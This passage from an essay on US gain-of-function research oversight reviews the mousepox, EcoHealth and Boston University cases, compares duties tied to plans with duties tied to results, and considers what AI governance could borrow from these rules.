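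Reviewers of the mousepox proposal would probably have seen a harmless attempt to control pests. The 2012 policy would not have covered the experiment because mousepox was not on its list, and the 2017 framework would not have covered it because mousepox doesn't infect people. The 2026 policy probably would, since it applies to animal diseases and counts dangerous information as a possible consequence. If so, the team would have had to stop and report within a day of suspecting what it had made.

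But the danger may have been foreseeable. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that scientists could have predicted it from earlier studies. A reviewer with the right knowledge might have seen the problem in the proposal, though that is easier to claim in hindsight.

### When the duty to report failed

The best-documented test of a duty to stop and report is an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required EcoHealth to stop the work and notify NIH if an engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

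One engineered virus unexpectedly made mice sicker than the natural one did. Zimmer and Mueller (2021) quote an NIH official's complaint that EcoHealth "failed to report this finding right away". The result was in a progress report that EcoHealth submitted nearly two years late, and NIH had not chased it. A government inspector general later agreed that EcoHealth should have reported immediately, but put part of the blame on NIH's limited guidance, according to The Intercept (2023). EcoHealth disputed that the experiment had shown "enhanced virus growth" at all, as Fox News reports. (NIH and prominent scientists say these viruses were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.)

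The condition included a numerical threshold, an order to stop and a duty to report. But the people who wanted to continue the work decided whether they had reached the threshold, and nobody else looked at the data in time. The threshold was also based on growth, while the more alarming result was how sick the mice became. An AI threshold based on a single benchmark could fail the same way.

### Whether the rule applied

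In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported making a hybrid of the original Covid-19 virus and the milder Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, compared with 100% for the original virus and none for Omicron. The university argued that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus and that the work was not gain-of-function research. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and reached the opposite conclusion.

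The two sides also disagreed about whether the university should have told NIH about the experiment. An NIH official said that the team's grant applications and progress reports had not made the experiment clear. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment with its own money and had no duty to tell NIH. Its biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work.

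The 2026 policy only partly resolves this. Universities that receive federal money must now check all their life sciences research against the definitions. But they report dangerous work funded from other sources only once a year, so the 24-hour rule seems not to apply to it. The policy also bans "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent without specifying which parent a hybrid should be compared with. A regulator would face the same difficulty with a merged AI model that is more dangerous than one of its parents and less dangerous than another.

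Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute that had funded the Wuhan work, had a similar argument at a Senate hearing in July 2021. Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, and Fauci denied it. Epstein concludes that Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required review under the 2017 framework.

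### Benefits, accidents and self-policing

Scientists who defend the research argue that it helps them prepare vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. In 2014 a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka called such work safe and essential, and said its benefits are hard to weigh in advance because results are often unexpected. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks objectively and compared the research with safer methods. The accidents that year at government laboratories, which should have been among the most careful in the country, strengthened the Cambridge group's case.

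Defenders also reasonably complain that the rules are vague. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the 2026 policy covers broad areas of research the country needs against outbreaks. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, considers it an attempt to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

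The evidence supports critics of self-policing. In the seven years after HHS adopted the 2017 framework, only four proposals went through its review. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the pathogens the framework covered. Some respondents probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But if even half of the 63 answers referred to separate projects that met the definition, most of the work that needed review never got it.

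### Plans compared with results

Duties tied to plans have worked better so far, though not well. HHS reviewed the four proposals before anyone had made the organisms. It approved two with changes that reduced the risk, funded only the safer parts of another and rejected the last. The EcoHealth grant tied its duty to results, and the report came about two years late.

That comparison rests on very few cases, and each kind of duty catches things the other misses. A review of plans could have stopped the H5N1 work but probably not the mousepox result. Both kinds have mostly failed when scientists had to decide whether the rule applied to their own work. The 2026 policy addresses this only for plans. An independent body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that a proposal is not dangerous, but there is no similar audit of laboratory results, so an unreported surprise could still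 go unnoticed.

### What AI governance has taken from this history

Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but writers on AI have borrowed more from the dispute over publication. In 2019 Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone reviewed how biology and other fields reduce the risks of research, to find practices that machine learning could copy. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned that openness often helps defenders in computer security but may not in AI. A software company can patch a flaw, but some dangers can't be fixed quickly.

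The 24-hour rule would be easy to apply to AI models. OpenAI would have met the deadline, since it announced its conclusion about Astra within a day, but it would have had to halt all the work instead of part of it.

Reviewing plans in advance transfers less well to AI, because Fouchier's proposal named the dangerous property he was looking for, whereas an AI developer usually trains a model to be better at almost everything. If review were required whenever experts thought a dangerous ability was reasonably likely, nearly every large training run in 2026 would need it. That may be right, but review would then be a general licensing requirement for frontier AI rather than a way to screen a few unusual experiments.

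The American policies are also enforced through federal grants, which the leading AI companies don't need. Epstein points out that no executive policy can control privately funded research without a statute, and a rule for AI developers would need one from the start. The 2026 policy doesn't fill this gap. It generally doesn't cover purely computational research, so if an AI model designs a dangerous virus, the ban applies only once a federally funded scientist plans to make it.
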